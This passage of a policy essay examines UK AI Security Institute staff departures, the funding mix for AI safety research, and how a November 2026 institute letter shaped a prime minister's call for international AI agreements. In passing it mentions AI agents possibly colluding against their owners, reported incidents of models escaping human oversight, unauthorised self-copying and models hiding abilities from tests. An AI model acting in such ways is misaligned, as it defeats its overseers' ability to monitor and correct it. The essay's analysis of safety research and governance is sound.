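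Irving said that UK AISI found it much easier to hire talented junior researchers than senior ones. Resolution wants experienced people and doesn't plan to recruit those who still need a lot of mentoring. It admits that this could worsen the shortage of experienced researchers elsewhere. UK AISI could train people for a few years and then lose them to organisations that would not have hired them as beginners.

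Other public bodies have lost leaders for different reasons. US CAISI had three heads in four months during 2026, amid a political struggle over who controlled it. ARIA replaced the first director of its Safeguarded AI programme. In 2025 the head of the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research institute with a much broader remit than safety, resigned after Peter Kyle told it to focus on defence and security. Kyle had made further government investment depend on the change, according to the BBC's *Head of UK's Turing AI Institute resigns after funding threat*, but 93 of the institute's staff had already signed a letter saying they lacked confidence in its leaders. UK AISI's case is unusual because members of a team left together to continue much the same research.

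### Training ground or failure to keep staff

On one reading, the government built a team and philanthropy then paid for it to grow. Resolution's founders say a major reason they joined forces was that they had worked together while some were at UK AISI and others at Timaeus. Running the Alignment Project also gave the institute's staff a close look at hundreds of research proposals and the people behind them. If Resolution finds a better way to align AI systems and publishes it, the British public will benefit even though the work happened in Berkeley.

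This reading gives the state a little too much credit for the people involved. Irving had led alignment teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the government, and Timaeus did not need government support to exist. The government more likely gave the team connections and time to develop a research agenda.

Philanthropy also had much more money by 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion or more in 2026. Transformer's $12 million figure for 2024 covered only technical alignment and oversight projects. The Resolution grant was Coefficient Giving's largest ever for AI safety. One of its typical grants now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. A public body could not easily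 give £120 million to one group in six weeks, and taxpayers would be right to object if it did so without a competition.

The other reading is that the government could not keep the people its programme relied on. The evidence for this is strong for the Alignment Project, whose most senior scientist and the person who ran its strategy and operations both left within months of the awards, when the projects had barely begun. The institute has not said that it dropped the second round because of these departures, but they probably made a second round harder to run.

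Irving moved to California for family reasons, which a higher salary in London would not have changed. Those reasons don't explain why his colleagues left too. Resolution has researchers in London, and any who came from UK AISI could have stayed in the city without changing jobs. His colleagues may have wanted a bigger computing budget or to keep working with Irving.

The move was probably good for alignment theory, which gained more money and a larger team, and bad for a grant programme that had promised researchers expert support and another chance to apply. UK AISI could have reduced the damage by giving more of the programme's work to people outside the team, such as the UKRI staff who had run the review for its systemic safety grants. It would have had less control over which research it funded, but the fund would have been less likely to stall when a few people left.

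## Whether public money moves the field from advocacy to engineering

When the UK government founded its institute in 2023, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword to DSIT's founding paper that the institute would move the discussion of AI risk away from the "speculative and philosophical" and further towards the "scientific and empirical". A stronger claim is that public money turns a field of campaigners into a field of engineers.

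### What the claim means

The easiest way to separate engineering from advocacy is to look at what people produce. Engineering, in this broad sense, produces things another specialist can run, check or build on, such as a test, a proof or a training method. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published RealityTest, which measures, in five languages and in both text and speech, whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask. Ten days later the institute released part of the software it uses for its own evaluations.

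Advocacy means trying to persuade somebody to adopt a law or policy. For example, the campaign group ControlAI asks the British government in a brief to turn the institute into a regulator that could license frontier developers and prohibit abilities such as unauthorised self-copying. The same person can write a benchmark and sign an open letter, so dividing people into advocates and engineers would be misleading.

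The claim has three parts, and any of them could be true without the others:

- Public money leads to technical work that would not otherwise happen.
- It brings researchers in from other fields.
- Campaigning loses ground as technical work grows.

DSIT's founding paper for the institute supports only the first two as aims. The ministry wanted the institute's evidence to inform British regulation and lay foundations for "technically grounded international governance", so it expected from the beginning that people would use the research in political arguments.

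### Who pays for technical safety work

State institutes joined a very small field. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reports that donors linked to effective altruism spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. UK AISI's planned budget for 2026/27 is worth about $80 million, twice what those donors spent in 2019.

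But private money has grown much faster since then. The table gives rough yearly totals in US dollars.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 | Main problem with the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four public programmes | About $130m | About $120m | They leave out other countries, AI Forge and general science grants |
| Philanthropy | About $440m | About $1.5bn | They mix commitments with spending and may count some money twice |
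| AI companies' own research | $400m to $700m | $560m to $1.05bn | The 2025 range is a rough estimate and the 2026 range only projects it forward |

The public row is the sum of the budgets of UK AISI, US CAISI and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, plus the average annual funding for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. It counts whole budgets, including the cost of staff who do no research.

Most of the philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving, which reported $351 million for 2025 and expected at least $1 billion for 2026. The rest of the 2025 total comes from Longview Philanthropy, which directed over $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which provided about $29 million. The latter figure is based on the 86% of the fund's $34 million round that *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* assigns to AI.

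Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) warns that its numbers for 2026 are often best guesses. For example, Longview's published running total rose by $177 million, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and the bulletin doubles that increase to estimate $354 million for the full year. This assumes that donors are as generous in the second half. The table also includes $100 million that Macroscopic Ventures plans to give and $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the middle of its planned range. It leaves out the OpenAI Foundation, which is likely to become a very large donor.

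The company figures are the weakest. They come from EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, which also puts philanthropic spending in 2025 at $150 million to $250 million, although Coefficient Giving alone reported more than that. *Safety Spending at Scale* also gives a government range of $100 million to $200 million, which fits the budgets in the table. The 2026 company range assumes that spending grew by 40% to 50%, the rate given on the same page.

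Companies can also decide for themselves what to call safety. An engineer who stops a chatbot from insulting customers may count as a safety researcher at one company and a product developer at another.

On these figures, the four public programmes supplied 10% to 13% of the money in 2025 and about 5% in 2026. Including the missing public programmes would raise both shares, but finding enough to match the growth in philanthropy would be hard. The British government has promised much more. The latest Budget added £500 million to an earlier £200 million, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). But that money also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so the part that will go to testing AI is unknown, and some of that may not be research.

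The field is certainly doing more technical work than it did in 2023. But governments can't take most of the credit for the growth.

### How much would have happened anyway

A small funder can still matter if it pays for work that nobody else would support. Economists have found that this happens less often than grant winners tend to suggest. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one additional publication over five years, an increase of 7%. They thought many unsuccessful applicants had found money elsewhere.

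A rejected applicant in American medical research has more funders to turn to than an alignment theorist had in 2025. But some safety groups already had many options. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, received more than $30 million in commitments that year from funders including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is more than the Alignment Project had to distribute worldwide when it opened. A public grant to such a group would probably add little.

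UK AISI could measure the effect of its own fund fairly cheaply by comparing the Alignment Project's 60 winners with the 41 shortlisted projects it did not fund. Suppose 25 of the 41 found other money and went ahead. At the same rate, about 37 of the 60 winners would have gone ahead without the fund, so the fund would have added only 23 projects. Each additional project would have cost about £1.2 million, compared with an average award of £450,000.

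The comparison would be imperfect because the winners were probably stronger and would have found other funders more easily, so the true number of additional projects might be lower than 23. But a foundation that no longer needs to support one of the winners can spend its money on something else. This is more useful if the foundation is short of money than if it is short of good projects. Philanthropic giving has risen sharply, so in 2026 a shortage of good projects is more likely than it was when the fund opened.

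The best case for public grants may be that they let someone other than the main philanthropic funders choose which research to support. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* remarks that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time. On the figures above, Coefficient Giving supplied about 80% of the philanthropic money in 2025 and at least two-thirds in 2026. If its staff wrongly reject an idea, the idea may never be funded. A government fund with different reviewers gives it a second chance, though the Alignment Project lost some of this advantage by relying heavily on UK AISI's own staff to judge bids.

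The case is much stronger for work inside the institutes. A foundation could not have bought the access needed for the October study of Mythos 5, or the secret knowledge needed for tests on weapons. The case is less clear for the free software. AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted UK AISI's evaluation tools, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, but a private group might eventually have built something similar.

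Public money seems to have produced technical work that would not otherwise exist. The evidence for this is good for testing that depends on the state's access and knowledge, and weak for grants. Outsiders will have trouble counting all such work, because the AI Security Institute cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives.

### Whether researchers changed fields

The Alignment Project funded economists, physicists and statisticians alongside people who already worked on alignment. Research on how scientists choose their topics suggests that using grants to turn economists into alignment researchers is expensive.

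NIH lets scientists propose their own topics for most of its grants, but it also sets money aside for topics it wants studied. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, compared these targeted calls with scientists' earlier work and estimated how much money it took to get scientists to apply for grants on less familiar topics.

In a simplified example, two calls each offer $1 million. Ten scientists apply to the one close to their usual work, and five apply to the one further from it. If the second call would attract ten applicants by offering $2 million, the extra distance costs the funder $1 million. Myers had to estimate this cost statistically, across many calls and scientists, because no two calls differ in only one way.

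Myers found that it took a lot of money to get a scientist to change topic even slightly, and concluded that the costs of switching are large. A scientist who changes topic has to read a new literature, find new collaborators and put aside projects that were going well. But Myers also found that targeted funding calls attracted more productive scientists, which might more than make up for the additional cost.

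His estimates are for money "in expectation", which accounts for the chance of getting nothing. By this measure the Alignment Project's offer was small. The average award was £450,000, but fewer than 7.5% of applicants won one, so an application was worth about £34,000 on average. Much of that would go on salaries and overheads, and applicants had to spend weeks on the bid. If alignment researchers resemble medical researchers, this is not enough to persuade many people to move far from their usual work.

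More than 800 teams applied anyway. Perhaps most of them were already close to the subject, or applied for reasons that had little to do with money. UK AISI's warning to career changers would also have discouraged some of the people a field-building programme most needs.

The comparison calls for caution. A biologist may need new equipment and trained staff to change topic, while a mathematician mostly needs time. Myers studied small moves within medicine, and the move from auction theory to AI agents may be larger. AI is also unusually prominent, so a scientist might switch out of interest in the subject or because students keep asking about it. I expect the main result to carry over to alignment, but not the dollar amounts.

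UK AISI partly avoided the problem by funding work close to what the researchers already did. Bergemann and Morris are still doing mechanism design, and Silverstein is testing an optimiser she had already helped develop, so none of them had to abandon a speciality. This is much cheaper than paying someone to start again, and it fits Myers's findings well. However, researchers who have changed their work only slightly can easily change back when the grant ends.

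Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses the same method without offering a grant. He arranges the subject by mathematical field so that readers can turn to their own, and ends each part with at least one open problem for a mathematician who has never worked on AI safety. One part, for logicians, concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if they cooperated.

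Levine describes a program called FairBot, which reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that the proof they need exists, even though each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. The basic version can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do, so Levine asks how long the proofs must be for two limited versions to cooperate. A logician can work on this without knowing how to train a language model, and the answer could help explain how AI agents that inspect each other's code might cooperate, or collude against their owners.

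New people have therefore entered the field, at least for the length of a grant. There is much less evidence that public money brought them in. A fair test would count the grantees who had published nothing on alignment before 2025, then check how many were still working on it two years after their grants ended. Nobody can run that test on most of the Alignment Project's grantees before 2029.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

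In November 2026, a prime minister based an appeal to the world on an institute's findings. This suggests that technical work is not replacing advocacy, because if it were, the findings should mostly interest other researchers.

In the AI Security Institute's four-page letter to Andy Burnham, its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They thought it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether it would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

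They also wrote that their field's current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

This is a technical judgement, but it is hard to hear without drawing a political conclusion. If an engineer reports that no test has shown a bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries, a minister who reads the report will find it difficult to keep sending them across, even though the engineer has not predicted a collapse or told anyone to close the bridge.

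Burnham read two passages of the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, on 30 November. He then proposed four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach while Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The table sets out what each principle would need from researchers and from governments.

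| Principle | Technical work it needs | Political decision it needs |
|---|---|---|
| People stay in control, can tell when AI is going wrong and can intervene | Better alignment methods and monitors | How much risk to accept |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Clear definitions and reliable records of what agents did | Whether to make reporting compulsory |
| Independent experts check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies | Tests that models can't recognise | Whether companies must let the experts in |
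| AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Safeguards that survive determined attacks | Which uses and users to restrict |

Research can't settle the last column. But the principles would mean very little without the middle column, because a government can't enforce a rule about control if nobody can tell whether a model is under control.

The directors' message became firmer as others repeated it. The directors wrote that they "remain highly uncertain". Burnham read those words aloud, then added in his own words that recursive self-improvement seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters story, attributed that phrase to the institute's letter. In the statement from the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham said that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". Anyone who read only the statement would not know how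 unsure the directors were.

The central message was also less new than it seemed. DSIT had written in 2023 that "our ability to develop powerful systems outpaces our ability to make them safe", and after three years of research the government had reached much the same conclusion. The evidence behind it had changed, and now included measured attack rates and real incidents. By Donelan's test, the discussion has become more empirical about what current models do, though it is still partly speculative about what future models will do, and probably has to be.

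Some of the evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

Burnham's appeal had other causes besides the letter. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter, and told MPs that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene. A cyberattack had just disrupted the work and pensions ministry, and Byrne's committee had published its report on AI safety less than two weeks earlier. The letter probably contributed mainly authority, because a prime minister who quotes his own government's scientists is harder to dismiss as an alarmist or a spokesman for the companies.

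Burnham then gave the scientists a more political job. Before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, the institute is to publish details of new international standards for governments to discuss. In 2023 DSIT said that the institute would "not determine government regulation". Draft standards don't break that promise, because governments can reject them, but they are much closer to rule-making than a benchmark.

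### Whether campaigning lost ground

Campaigning grew in 2026, and technical researchers did some of it. On 9 September, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk then surged, partly because company leaders called for a slowdown.

AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Burnham faced questions in the House of Commons the same month, after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI threatening the human species within ten years at more than 10%. The figure is a judgement rather than an experimental result, and it attracted attention partly because Hubinger is a technical expert.

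Campaigners have also used technical findings. ARI (2026), an American campaign group, joined FAR.AI and others in asking the US Senate for binding safety standards. They cited incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight, and called for compulsory independent evaluations. FAR.AI, the research group that had raised more than $30 million, was therefore both doing experiments and lobbying for a law. In Britain, PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* argued for going much further.

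People who work for the state keep their political opinions. Geoffrey Irving, for example, publicly favours slowing AI development. Levine's paper consists mostly of theorems and open problems, but he suggests in a footnote that the safest course may be not to build superhuman AI until there is a sound science of it. He also notes that an MP had introduced a bill in the Commons to ban superintelligence and that a similar bill was forthcoming in Congress.

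The overlap between advocacy and engineering is older than the institutes. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published the FairBot theorem with four others. Christiano later joined the US institute, and Yudkowsky became one of the best-known campaigners for stopping the development of superintelligence.

The available counts are too rough to show whether the ratio of technical staff to campaigners has risen. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts both technical and non-technical workers, but for some organisations it relies on a guess about what fraction of staff worked on AI safety. A reader also objected that it included Google DeepMind but left out Anthropic and OpenAI. Leaving out companies with large safety teams could easily change the ratio.

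Public money does not appear to be moving the field away from advocacy. Technical work has made campaigners more persuasive by giving them real incidents to cite, where they once had mostly thought experiments. The policies they want would also create demand for engineers. If Parliament adopted ControlAI's proposal to prohibit unauthorised self-copying, engineers would have to build a test that detects it and check that models weren't hiding the ability.

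### Whether research delays regulation

Some critics worry instead that a technical framing turns political choices into research questions, letting a government postpone a law by paying for another study. They can point to DSIT's founding paper, which described a better understanding of AI's abilities and risks as "the first step", which would "then" inform regulation. More than three years later, Parliament still has not given UK AISI legal powers.

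For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half on AI safety and half on AI ethics, a field that has paid more attention to injustice and present harms. An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. By this measure, 95.4% did not seriously engage with the other field. Only 59 papers tried to combine the fields' concerns while taking their disagreements seriously.

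Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers can deflect difficult questions by calling for a focus on technical work. For example, a team that tests a benefits agency's AI system might measure its error rate precisely but never ask whether the agency should use AI for that decision. But they also say that keeping quiet about such disputes lets researchers get on with their work and can protect their funding when politics becomes polarised. The American institute's experience with words like "fairness" suggests this benefit is real.

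The study suggests that technical papers tend to ignore neighbouring fields, which could make laws easier to delay. It does not show that technical research does delay them, because most papers in any field have the same habit, and the collection ends in July 2025, before the events that changed British politics.

The British record partly supports the critics. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute, said in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies can't be left to "mark their own homework". But the institute his government created had to ask the companies for access to their systems. Ministers could also point to the institute when asked what they were doing about AI, which probably made them more comfortable without a law.

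However, the research later made that position harder to defend. Ministers became more willing to legislate in 2026 as evidence of misbehaviour accumulated, and Burnham used the institute's findings to argue for intervention. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. The institute's scientists rely on the goodwill of companies that may not like the rules the scientists' results support.

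The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, when its AI Office was barely running, so it decided that developers should have legal duties without waiting for three years of state-funded evaluations. Research can make such duties more precise and easier to enforce, but British ministers chose to delay imposing them. The uncertainty in the November letter gives ministers no good reason to delay further, because the institute's directors can't say when better evidence about much more capable systems will arrive, or whether it will arrive before the systems do.
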